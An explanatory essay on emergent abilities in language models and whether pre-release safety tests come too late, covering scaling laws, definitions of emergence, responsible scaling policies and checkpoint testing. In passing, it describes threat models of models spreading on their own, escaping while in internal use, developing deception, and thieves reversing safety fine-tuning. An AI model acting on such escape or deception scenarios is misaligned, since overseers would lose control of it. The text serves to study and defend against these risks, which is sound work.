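# Emergent abilities, unpredictability and the objection that pre-release tests of AI models come too late

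## How AI models are trained, and where a release test fits

A release test checks an AI model for dangerous abilities shortly before its developer offers it to outside users. The developer runs the test, or an outside group working with the developer does. Texts from 2023 call it pre-deployment evaluation. That year, researchers proposed that regulators or industry bodies require such tests for the most capable models, and several leading developers have since built safety policies around them. Critics say that a test at that point comes too late. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what happens to a model in the months before release and how much of that the developer could have foreseen.

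### Tokens, weights and compute

Most of the models in this debate are large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. To produce a sentence, software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers train the model to predict the next token in enormous quantities of existing text, where the correct token is always known. This simple objective produces a broad range of skills, including translation, question answering and writing code, as Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) noted in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by 24 authors from universities, policy institutes and AI companies.

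The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units and the connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right tokens more probable. Nobody writes the skills in by hand, so developers have to test for them afterwards. For practical purposes, the finished weights are the model. They are stored in computer files, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. Running a model costs vastly less than training one, so, as Anderljung and colleagues pointed out, many more people could afford to misuse a leading model than could afford to make it.

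Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, estimated that the largest training runs probably used over 10^26 FLOP. Compute for the largest runs had been growing about fivefold a year, and a leading model's compute cost roughly $500 million. Algorithms also become an estimated two to six times as efficient each year, so the same number of operations produces a better model. Some company policies account for this by spacing tests by effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, a run of 10^26 FLOP counts as 3 × 10^26 relative to the previous year's algorithms.

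As a result, raw compute has become a poorer guide to ability. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the models it released that year had used no more than 10^26 FLOP across all stages of training. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a note on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took this as bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring compute.

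### Loss and scaling laws

Loss is the model's average error on its training objective. For a language model the error on a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Over a text of T tokens:

loss = −(1/T) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the true first token, and so on. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. A model that gave the true token a probability of one quarter every time would have a loss of about 1.39. Developers often quote perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. In this example the perplexity is 4, which corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely tokens.

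Loss matters here because it falls in a regular way. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that it declines as a power law with model size, with the amount of data and with compute, in some cases across more than seven orders of magnitude. A fitted curve of this sort is a scaling law, and its basic form is:

L(C) = L∞ + a × C^(−α)

C stands for compute (or for model size, or data), L∞ is a floor that the loss cannot go below at any scale, a is a constant, and α sets how fast the loss approaches the floor. α tends to be small. If it is 0.05, ten times the compute removes about 11 percent of the loss above the floor, and removing half of that loss takes roughly a million times the compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats such a law as a local fit to experiments and not as a theorem,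 because different experimental conditions give different slopes.

Recent data support this caution. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's internal loss figures and proposed perplexity as a common yardstick for developers. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, examined the figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The paper's chart plots loss against date rather than compute, so it does not show that any scaling law broke down. But a forecast that extended the 2022 to 2025 trend would have badly underestimated the fall in 2026.

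Even an accurate scaling law forecasts only a model's average error, or loss. A developer may know fairly well how low a planned model's loss will be but not whether the model will be able to find an exploitable flaw in software.

### From trial models to release

Before training a large model, developers train small, cheap ones. They fit curves to the results and use the curves to decide how large the full model should be and how much data it needs. The model needs enough weights to represent what is in the data, and enough data to train those weights properly. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed that developers also look for danger at this stage, by testing earlier and experimental models and trying to forecast the results of the planned run. They noted, however, that trial models give little warning of emergent abilities, which are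 absent in small models and present only in larger ones.

The main training run, or pre-training, comes next. Tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months processing the data that the developer has collected and filtered. Staff save copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, to see how the run is going. Each checkpoint is a full set of weights, so staff can already run and test it, and a thief could in principle steal it. At the end of the run the developer has a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but is not yet much use as an assistant.

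Developers fine-tune the base model by training it further on examples of the behaviour they want and then applying reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training process rewards the good ones. The reward sometimes reflects human preferences. For mathematics and code, it can depend on an automatic check that the answer is right. Developers usually alternate between these techniques and tests until the model meets their specifications.

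Much of a model's ability can come from this stage, and pre-training loss does not measure it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pre-training losses were about equal, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pre-training. He adds, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

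Developers then combine the model with other software, which may include filters that block harmful requests, a web browser, or scaffolding (code that lets the model plan, use tools and carry out a task over many steps). The system's capabilities depend on these additions as well as on the model's weights.

Developers test the model throughout this process, and more intensively towards the end. Some tests are sets of questions or tasks that are scored automatically. In others, specialists spend days trying to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model, which is called red-teaming. Internal use is distinct from testing and means that the developer's own staff or systems use the unreleased model for real work, such as writing the company's code. Outsiders see little of this use, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* singled out systems that companies use only internally as an area where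 public knowledge is especially limited.

The release test comes at the end of this sequence. By the time it starts, complete weights have existed for some time, first as checkpoints and then as a finished model. Fine-tuning has changed the model's behaviour, and staff have connected it to tools and perhaps worked with it for weeks. A developer can run the test before or after its staff adopt the model widely, and either way the test precedes release. Anderljung and colleagues observed that the line between development and deployment blurs in practice, because companies often try models out on a small scale with paid crowdworkers or their own employees before a wide release.

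A company can release a model by keeping the weights on its own computers and letting customers send requests. It can then restrict or withdraw the model later. If it instead publishes the weights for anyone to download, it cannot recall them.

A model's abilities keep changing after release, as developers fine-tune it on new data and connect it to new tools, and as users find better ways to prompt it. OpenAI's GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did much better on some problems when prompted to reason step by step. Shevlane and colleagues therefore wanted developers to evaluate risky updates before launching them, and to repeat the whole process after a large change to a model.

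### What the 2023 proposals wanted from release tests

Two papers, both with authors from the leading companies, did the most to set out the case for release tests. Shevlane and colleagues, about half of them at Google DeepMind, published theirs in May 2023. They were concerned with extreme risks, such as damage on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and asked developers to establish whether a model is capable of causing such harm and whether it is inclined to. Early versions of such tests already existed. Before the wider release of GPT-4 and Claude, ARC Evals, which later became METR, had tested whether the models could spread on their own, for instance by acquiring money and computing power. Because good testing is slow, Shevlane and colleagues suggested that industry standards or regulation could set a minimum duration for pre-deployment evaluation,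 including the time that outside researchers and auditors have with the model, but they did not propose a specific length.

Anderljung and colleagues followed in July with a list of minimum safety standards. The first was a risk assessment that draws on tests of a model's dangerous abilities and of how reliably people can control it. The others were scrutiny by outside experts, fixed rules for how to release a model given its assessed risk, and continued monitoring after release. Under these rules, a developer could release a model without extra restrictions if the assessment found no severe risk. If real uncertainty remained, the developer would watch the model closely, perhaps for 12 months. A model with both dangerous and safe uses would need safeguards such as identity checks on customers. If the developer could not reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, it should not release the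 model, should protect it from theft and should consider deleting it.

In their white paper, Anderljung and colleagues cited a survey of 51 experts in which 98 percent agreed that leading developers should assess risks before deployment, and 94 percent agreed that they should also do so before training. Company employees helped write the paper, and in a short summary also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager acknowledged that readers might suspect a bias towards industry and called the suspicion healthy.

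Both papers recommended testing during training as well as before release. Shevlane and colleagues also thought that a highly capable model might need evaluation even before internal use, notably as a coding assistant.

### The comparison with cars, drugs and toys

The 2023 papers drew on the familiar idea of testing a product before sale. Shevlane and colleagues mentioned food, drugs, airliners and cars as industries where safety rules depend on tools for assessing new products. Anderljung and colleagues compared a licence to deploy a model with the rule that companies may sell a drug only after proper testing.

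In January 2025 METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* questioned whether the kind of pre-release testing used for other products suits AI. Carmakers crash-test cars, toy companies check for choking hazards and manufacturers run clinical trials of medical devices, but METR argued that these products mainly endanger the consumer. Cars also kill pedestrians, but a new car does little harm to the public before it leaves the factory, so a test before sale still comes before nearly all the damage it could do. METR argued that merely possessing a powerful model, or using it inside the company, can endanger people who never bought anything. It compared such models instead to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which require strict security long before deployment.

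Anderljung and colleagues had already found precedents of this second kind. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate even for test flights, and most people who possess certain dangerous biological agents must register with the government, undergo security checks and accept inspections. METR still considered release tests probably necessary, because they can prevent many of the harms that outside users would cause, but described them as insufficient on their own.

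The objection to relying on release tests is that a model may develop dangerous abilities during training that no one foresaw, and may do harm before anyone runs the test. This could happen if someone steals the model, if its developer uses it internally, or if the model acts on its own.

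## What "emergent ability" meant in 2022

Between October 2021 and June 2022, a few papers and essays about the effects of scale developed the idea that a larger model may have abilities nobody foresaw. "Emergent" became the usual word for such abilities, but authors used it in several senses, which have different consequences for release tests.

### Predictable loss, unpredictable tasks

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic pointed out that developers could forecast a model's loss from scaling laws, and that a lower loss tended to go with better average results across many tasks. But performance on a particular task might stay flat through several rounds of scaling and then rise sharply. The researchers compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a single day. Any one task accounts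 for a tiny share of the text a model might produce, so performance on it can change fast while the average hardly moves.

They gave three examples from published results. The first was OpenAI's GPT-3, which came in several sizes, measured in parameters (roughly, the number of weights). Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for the 13-billion version and 80 percent for the 175-billion version. The second was DeepMind's Gopher, which was tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25 percent. Versions below 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent, and the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60 percent. The third was a set of Google models that write short programs. The share of programs that solved a given problem rose from 6 to 13 percent as the models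 grew from 68 to 138 billion parameters. This increase is less striking than the others because the success rate only doubled when the size doubled, and it looks steep only in comparison with the very small gains at earlier sizes.

Ganguli and colleagues said that in their experience, which they called anecdotal, such jumps happened in a minority of tasks but were not especially rare. They wanted a systematic study of how often jumps occur and whether anything signals them in advance.

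Their other recommendations came from a worry about companies' incentives. Scaling laws make large models a fairly safe investment, so companies will keep building them, even though their unpredictable abilities make it hard to anticipate what happens after deployment. They proposed publicly supported computing power for academics, more red-teaming before deployment, prizes for people who find ways to break a model, and experiments with new forms of oversight and regulation. They also asked for evaluations that search for new abilities as well as measuring known ones. Unpredictability was at this point an argument for testing models before deployment, and the objection that such tests come too late arose later in the debate.

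### Steinhardt's essays

Researchers at Stanford had already used the word in 2021, in a report on what they called foundation models, to describe behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". Steinhardt (2021), in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, instead defined emergence as a qualitative change in behaviour that comes from varying a quantity. He took the idea from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Steinhardt expected hacking and deception to be among the abilities that emerged. He estimated that a new capability took between six months and five years to go from its first signs to being everywhere, and that large institutions often needed longer to respond.

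Steinhardt developed the idea in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* in January 2022. A little uranium does nothing special, but enough of it packed densely produces a nuclear reaction. In small populations nearly everyone has to farm or hunt, while in larger ones people can specialise. Steinhardt called both changes emergent, although the uranium case is sudden and specialisation is gradual. He used a separate term, phase transitions, for the sudden cases.

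He soon departed from this usage. A week later, in *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor* (2022), he described emergent capabilities as those nobody had explicitly designed or intended, which is close to the Stanford definition he had set aside. In a later essay, *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*, he called emergent properties "by nature discontinuous", dropping the distinction between emergence and phase transitions. He also offered a rule of thumb in that essay that an ability is a good candidate to emerge next if it would help a model lower its training loss and existing models lack it.

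### The definition and its evidence

Most later authors cite the definition that Wei, Tay and colleagues gave in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (June 2022), adapted from Steinhardt's January essay. They called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and concluded that nobody could predict it simply by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a graph of score against training compute, scores stay flat near chance, then rise well above it.

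The conclusion about prediction applies only to forecasts made from small models' scores. If every small model scores near chance, a line through those scores stays near chance and misses any later rise. Some other measurement of the small models might still help predict the rise. Wei and colleagues looked for one and found that, on six tasks, small models' loss improved while their scores stayed near chance. But they could not use this to predict where the scores would rise.

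Much of their evidence comes from few-shot prompting, in which the user puts a few worked examples in the prompt and asks a new question, with no further training. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, the amount used for its 13-billion-parameter version. Google's LaMDA scored close to zero until about 10^23 FLOP. On MMLU, versions of GPT-3, Gopher and DeepMind's Chinchilla trained with around 10^22 FLOP did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better.

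Models took longer to succeed at the Word in Context test, in which a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest versions of GPT-3 and Chinchilla scored no better than chance. GPT-3's developers had suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause, and recommended training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM then succeeded without that change, using 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's compute.

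Wei and colleagues also applied the term to techniques that help only large models. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with at least about 10^23 FLOP. Training a model to write down intermediate results helped with eight-digit addition from about 9 × 10^19 FLOP, in a model with 40 million parameters, so "larger models" can still be quite small. The thresholds in their full list span a factor of nearly 30,000.

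These tasks are harmless in themselves. Wei and colleagues named hidden backdoors, inadvertent deception and harmful content as possible risks of future models. They gave no scaling curve for these risks, so the case for expecting dangerous abilities to emerge in the same way rested on analogy.

### How few models lie behind each curve

Each point on these graphs represents a separate, finished model. Large models are expensive, so the points are few and often far apart. The figures below come from the model details that Wei and colleagues listed.

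| Family | Models | Compute of the two largest models (FLOP) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 8 | 2.3 × 10^22 and 3.1 × 10^23 | 14-fold |
| LaMDA | 13 | 1.2 × 10^23 and 5.5 × 10^23 | 5-fold |
| Gopher | 4 | 1.3 × 10^22 and 5.5 × 10^23 | 43-fold |
| Chinchilla | 4 | 8.5 × 10^21 and 5.6 × 10^23 | 66-fold |
| PaLM | 3 | 2.9 × 10^23 and 2.5 × 10^24 | 9-fold |

Gopher's MMLU score rises from roughly chance to 60 percent between its two largest versions, with no model in between. The graph would look the same whether the score leapt somewhere in that 43-fold gap in compute or climbed by about 20 points with each tenfold increase. LaMDA is better evidence of sharp increases because it has 13 versions, with smaller gaps between the large ones.

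The graphs also don't follow any model through its training. All the GPT-3 versions trained on 300 billion tokens and differ in size, so moving right on the graph means switching to a bigger model. About 7 percent of the way through its training, after some 22 billion tokens, the 175-billion-parameter version had used as much compute as the finished 13-billion one. The graphs don't show how well it could add at that point, and its ability to do arithmetic may have appeared within a day or developed over weeks. To find out, researchers have to test checkpoints from a single run.

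### BIG-Bench's measure of breakthroughs

Some of this evidence came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers and published in the same month. Its authors tried to put a number on sudden improvement. They used two measures, linearity and "breakthroughness", whose formulas *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) restates. With the scores y₁, y₂, … arranged from the smallest model to the largest:

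linearity = R / √(mean of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

breakthroughness = R / √(median of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

R is the highest score minus the lowest, made negative if the smaller of the two models scored higher. The measures differ only in how they average the steps in score between neighbouring models. A single very large step greatly raises the mean, which linearity uses, but barely changes the median, which breakthroughness uses, so linearity falls and breakthroughness stays high.

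Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, use the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent. R is 85 and the steps between scores are 5, 10 and 70. Dividing R by the median step of 10 gives a breakthroughness of 8.5, while linearity is about 2.1. Four models that rose from 5 to 90 percent in equal steps would score 3 on both measures.

The formula has weaknesses. Scores of 0.5, 1, 2 and 9 percent also give 8.5, although even the best of these models is poor at the task. If most of the small models score zero, the median step is zero and the result is undefined, even though people most readily call this pattern emergent. The formula uses compute only to order the models, so a jump across Gopher's 43-fold gap in compute counts the same as a jump across a twofold gap.

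Other researchers soon treated the two ideas as near equivalents. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) compared 12 BIG-Bench tasks that improve steadily with 6 that improve by breakthrough, and likened the second group to emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues classified tasks by hand rather than by formula. Two of them sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks, and acknowledged that the meaning of "near-random" was partly a matter of judgement. They labelled 67 tasks as emergent and 58 as smoothly improving. No model beat chance on another 45, and the remaining 40 fitted none of these groups. Of the 67 emergent tasks, 42 emerged only with PaLM, a family of three models.

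The two methods sometimes classify the same task differently. Berti and colleagues report that a task on the periodic table scored high on breakthroughness, but Wei and colleagues listed it as smoothly improving. The BIG-Bench paper also reported that some leaps disappeared when the scoring gave partial credit, and critics of emergence later built on this observation.

### Thresholds that move

Wei and colleagues wrote that the scale at which an ability first appears depends on the model's architecture, training method and data, and that better data can lower it. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion performed near chance, but PaLM with 62 billion did better than chance. That version of PaLM was trained with slightly less compute than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA. Wei and colleagues suspected that part of the reason was PaLM's training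 data, which had more code and more languages than LaMDA's, but they could not confirm this because testing each difference separately would have cost too much.

The scale needed for an ability also falls once researchers know what they are looking for. In early experiments, fine-tuning a model to follow written instructions worked only on models with at least 68 billion parameters. Another group soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. A regulator who set a safe limit at the compute where an ability first appeared would therefore have to keep lowering it.

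### Four meanings

*Position* (Rogers and Luccioni, 2023) listed the claim that language models have emergent properties among five common claims that researchers usually make without mentioning their many caveats. For release tests, it helps to distinguish abilities that appear sharply, abilities no one foresaw, abilities no one deliberately trained for, and abilities people discover only after training. Writers often treated these as the same, though an ability can fit one description and not another.

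Sharpness refers to how steeply performance rises with scale. The standard example is GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition, which went from 8 to 80 percent between neighbouring versions. A sharp change can still be predictable. Steinhardt used the example of ice, which melts abruptly but at a known temperature. Similarly, once researchers had published GPT-3's results, a developer training a similar model could expect it to do arithmetic at a similar scale.

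Whether an ability is unforeseen depends on what people knew and expected. For example, GPT-3's developers had studied its failure on the Word in Context benchmark and recommended a redesign that turned out to be unnecessary. PaLM's success was surprising because their explanation was mistaken, and it would have been just as surprising if PaLM's score had risen gradually.

Developers train a base model to predict tokens, so they do not deliberately train it for most of what it can do. An ability can arise this way without appearing suddenly or being hard to predict. GPT-3 set a record on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, without special training for it, and scores on that test rose smoothly with scale. Wei and colleagues therefore said that such abilities were not necessarily emergent. Developers can also train for an ability deliberately and see gains only in large models. When Google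 researchers fine-tuned models to follow instructions, the training harmed models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only much larger ones.

Some abilities go unnoticed until somebody asks for them. Ganguli and colleagues gave language models short descriptions of criminal defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each would reoffend. The models weren't built for this, and Ganguli and colleagues thought that nobody should use them for it. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 percent of the time, close to the 66 percent accuracy of COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool. When the prompt mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.2 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, similarly discovered that they could steer it to any topic.

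A release test can still catch an ability that developers failed to foresee, although by then the finished model has existed for some time. Even an early test will miss an ability that nobody thinks to look for.

### How the term is used now

Wei and colleagues' definition is still the most common in academic work, according to Berti and colleagues. *Emergence* (2025), a survey spanning physics to computer science, repeats it and reports more than 5,500 citations of the 2022 paper. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook for graduate students, adds that emergent abilities "appear suddenly", but notes that other researchers dispute this. Other meanings are also in use. Writing as a philosopher, Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, describes emergent abilities as ones that appear unexpectedly and without explicit training,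 and that nobody can derive from the behaviour of single artificial neurons.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, reject the prevailing usage. They find that AI researchers apply the word to sudden jumps on benchmarks or to abilities that nobody explicitly trained for, and argue that neither is emergence as complex-systems scientists use the term. For them, a system has emergent properties when a new and simpler description is enough to predict its behaviour. For example, engineers can predict the flow of water from its mass and pressure without tracking each molecule. Such emergence need not be abrupt. To show it in a language model, researchers would have to find a comparable simplification inside the network. Berti and colleagues adopt this standard and report that most of the 137 abilities Wei and colleagues catalogued have not been tested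 against it. The objection is fair as a point about terminology, but it does little to settle the argument about release tests, because a model that can break into computers is dangerous whether or not its skill has a compact internal description.

Berti and colleagues also describe work by Sun and Wang, who objected in 2025 that the evidence for sharp jumps came from a handful of famous models. They analysed two sets of publicly ranked models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. They proposed the term "gradual emergent abilities", which would have made little sense to readers who took emergence to mean a jump. Their sample is much larger, but it mixes models with different data and training methods. If each family of models has its own threshold, as the 2022 results suggest, the average over thousands of models could rise gradually even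 though individual families jump.

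## The argument that release tests come too late, premise by premise

The objection to relying on release tests combines two claims that AI researchers and policy experts made in 2023, one about unforeseen abilities and one about harm before release. Together they form an argument in five steps:

1. Some abilities appear abruptly as developers scale models up.
2. Developers cannot forecast when a particular ability will appear.
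3. A dangerous ability may therefore be present from some unknown point in training.
4. A model can cause serious harm before release, through internal use, through theft of its weights, or by its own actions during training and testing.
5. A test shortly before release can therefore come too late.

No author in 2023 set out the argument in this form. Anderljung and colleagues came closest, but they made its points in separate parts of their white paper, to support several different recommendations. The other texts of that year deal mainly with either unexpected abilities or harm before release.

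### Abilities that nobody expected

Anderljung and colleagues called the first two premises the Unexpected Capabilities Problem. They meant that dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and go unnoticed, both during development and after deployment. They relied on the 2022 work of Wei and colleagues for evidence of sudden improvement, and gave modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi as examples. They acknowledged that other researchers attributed such jumps to the choice of metric.

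Part of the problem would remain even if every ability grew smoothly, because a general-purpose model can attempt more tasks than anyone can test. Failures can also stay hidden until long after release. Years after OpenAI first deployed GPT-3, a user found a nonsense word that made it malfunction.

Anderljung and colleagues took this as a reason for more testing before release. They reasoned that if abilities are hard to predict, rules that don't require enough testing may let a dangerous model through. Ganguli and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion in 2022. Unpredictability on its own therefore supports release tests, and counts against relying on them only if harm can also happen earlier.

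Shevlane and colleagues wrote that new models display abilities "often unforeseen by their developers". Their claim is about whether developers can foresee abilities, not how quickly those abilities appear. A company could train a model with skills in deception, cyberattack or weapons design without trying to.

The third premise applies these ideas to the training of a single model. That requires an extra assumption, because the 2022 graphs compared finished models, not checkpoints from one run. Anderljung and colleagues made this assumption in a footnote, where they wrote that it might be sensible to require companies to assess a model partway through training, in case a dangerous ability emerged and then spread or grew worse.

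That footnote comes closer than anything else in these texts to stating the whole argument, because it combines an unexpected ability, a time before release and the possibility that the model gets out. In another footnote, the same authors added that people may not learn how important it was to contain a model until someone has published, reproduced or stolen it.

### Harm from a model that is still in the laboratory

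Anderljung and colleagues wrote that it was feasible to steal a model before deployment, and they expected well-resourced adversaries to make more sophisticated attempts as models gained strategic value. They also pointed out that a company might never intend to release a model widely, and could instead use it to develop intellectual property and sell that. Such a model might never undergo a release test.

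For these reasons they thought that a licence to deploy might be inadequate for the most dangerous models, and that governments might license development too. A developer would then have to show, for example, that it could protect its models from theft and assessed the risks before each new training run. They supported licensing only where there was evidence of potential large-scale harm, and warned that it could be too burdensome for the models of 2023.

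Beth Barnes led ARC Evals, which later became METR. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview from June 2023, she wanted a company to pass a safety evaluation before it built a much larger model, "not just before they deploy it", because deployment inside the company or to early customers could be almost as risky as deployment to everyone. Her group concentrated on whether models could spread on their own. Barnes said the damage from most technologies tends to be limited because a person has to decide to use them, but a model that sought power could operate without anyone making that decision.

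In September her group proposed that companies adopt responsible scaling policies, in which a developer states which abilities it can handle safely with its current protections and at what point it would stop. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives the example of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Its developer would need restrictions that stop staff and customers from getting this help, and security strong enough to prevent theft of the weights. Without the restrictions, the developer should not deploy the model even internally. Without the security, it is not safe to build the model at all. A developer that already has such a model but whose security is too weak should protect the weights as well as it can and develop no more models with that ability until its security improves.

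Anthropic (2023) had published its own Responsible Scaling Policy a week earlier. The policy distinguished deployment risks, which come from active use of a model, from containment risks, which "arise from merely possessing a powerful AI model". Its two examples of containment risk were a thief using a stolen model to produce weapons of mass destruction and a model escaping on its own while staff were using it.

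Anthropic counted misuse by its own staff as a deployment risk, although it could happen before any customer had access, so the boundary between deployment and containment risks does not fall at release. Containment risk therefore doesn't cover all the harm possible before release, which includes harm from any kind of internal use. Anthropic promised to have containment measures in place before it trained a model at the next level of danger, and deployment measures in place before anyone inside or outside the company used the model.

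Anthropic did not believe merely possessing 2023 models posed a significant risk of catastrophe, so its containment measures were precautions for future models. Its policy has changed a good deal since then, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4.

In 2023, few incidents supported the fourth premise. The closest case that Anderljung and colleagues listed was LLaMA, a language model whose weights Meta offered to approved researchers. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites. But this was a leak after a limited release, not a theft before any release. Shevlane and colleagues thought that deployment greatly increases a model's exposure to the outside world, and so its possible risk. That seems right for misuse by outsiders, since a public chatbot gives them far more opportunities than an internal tool does. The fourth premise is compatible with this,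 because it requires only that the risk before release be serious in its own right. The later record of incidents and thefts can help settle whether it is.

### Earlier tests, not fewer

These authors objected to a single test at the end, and most of them wanted to add earlier ones. None of them proposed giving up release tests.

Shevlane and colleagues' first line of defence was to avoid training a dangerous model at all. They said developers should delay or pause a training run if tests before or during it gave a sufficiently worrying result. Developers could then look for the cause, change the data or the training method, or settle for a smaller model. To make pausing easier, Shevlane and colleagues advised companies to have other work ready for the idle chips and to avoid promising customers a particular model by a particular date. In the survey of 51 experts that Anderljung and colleagues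 cited, 93 percent agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous abilities.

If nobody can forecast where an ability will appear, a cautious developer can take small steps and check after each one. Barnes recommended this for models more capable than GPT-4 and gave a hundredfold increase in training compute as an example of a step to avoid. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that a standard might limit each new model to some multiple of the compute used for the largest model known to be safe, adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools.

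Early tests also have weaknesses. Anthropic noted that a partly trained model has not yet had all the fine-tuning that brings out its abilities, so a test may underestimate it. A serious test can also take a long time, so developers must either pause training or continue without the result. In its 2023 proposal, METR raised the problem that tests sensitive enough to give early warning may produce constant false alarms.

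But late tests can mislead too. Shevlane and colleagues pointed out that results from the end of development may reveal little about the base model, especially if the developer has fine-tuned it to behave safely. Someone who stole the model could reverse that fine-tuning. Anthropic thought doing so would almost certainly cost less than 1 percent of the cost of training, so it applied its danger threshold to a model at any stage of training.

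Testing can itself expose people to harm. Shevlane and colleagues warned that a badly managed test of whether a model can spread could let the model spread. A developer who tests earlier may therefore need to secure the test environment earlier.

### A thought experiment with two kinds of growth

The argument has more premises than its conclusion requires. A model that fails its release test had the dangerous ability before the test began. If it could also have done harm before then, the test may have come too late, whether the ability appeared in a day or over several months. Surprise helps explain why the developer had not already protected the model, since a developer who foresaw the ability could have secured the weights and restricted internal use before training started.

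Suppose a model's training lasts 120 days. Staff start using the model for real work on day 130, the developer runs the release test on day 180, and customers get access on day 200. A test for a dangerous ability gives a score from 0 to 100, and the model is dangerous at 60. The developer also tests a checkpoint every 30 days during training, and would halt the run at a score of 40. Assume every test is accurate and takes no time.

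With smooth growth, the score rises by half a point a day, reaching 45 on day 90 and 60 on day 120, when training ends. With abrupt growth, it stays at 5 until day 99 and then jumps to 70. In the version with no exposure before release, nobody can steal the weights, nobody uses the model for real work, and the model cannot affect anything outside its test environment.

| | No exposure before release | Exposure before release |
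|---|---|---|
| **Smooth growth** | The release test is in time. | A developer who relies on the release test learns of the danger 60 days late. The checkpoint test on day 90 gives 30 days' warning. |
| **Abrupt growth** | The release test is in time. | A developer who relies on the release test learns of the danger 81 days late. The checkpoint test on day 120 finds it 21 days late. |

The release test comes too late if there is exposure and in time if there isn't, whether the ability grows smoothly or abruptly. Exposure alone is therefore enough to support the conclusion. Abruptness matters for the checkpoint tests, which catch smooth growth before the model becomes dangerous. In the abrupt case, the score on day 90 is still 5, and testers can't tell from it what will happen nine days later.

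The jump causes this trouble only if it is unforeseen as well as abrupt. If the developer knew the jump would come around day 99, it could finish its security work or stop training by day 98. More frequent tests would also shorten the delay. With a test every ten days, the developer would find the ability on day 100, one day after it appeared.

Staff do not start using the model until day 130, so the checkpoint test on day 120 protects against harm from internal use even if the ability appeared abruptly. Theft is harder to deal with, because a thief could take the dangerous weights at any time from day 99, and finding the ability on day 120 would not recover stolen weights. Only security already in place on day 99 would help, which is why METR wanted that security in place before a developer built such a model. If the ability grows smoothly, the developer can pause on day 90, when the score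 is 45, and improve its security before continuing.

Anthropic's 2023 policy applied similar reasoning to compute. It called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, designed to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six short of danger. In the worst case, a model just misses the warning level at one test and has four times the effective compute by the next, which still leaves it a factor of 1.5 short of danger. This margin depends on warning signs appearing that far in advance. An ability that went from undetectable to dangerous within a threefold increase could do so between two tests.
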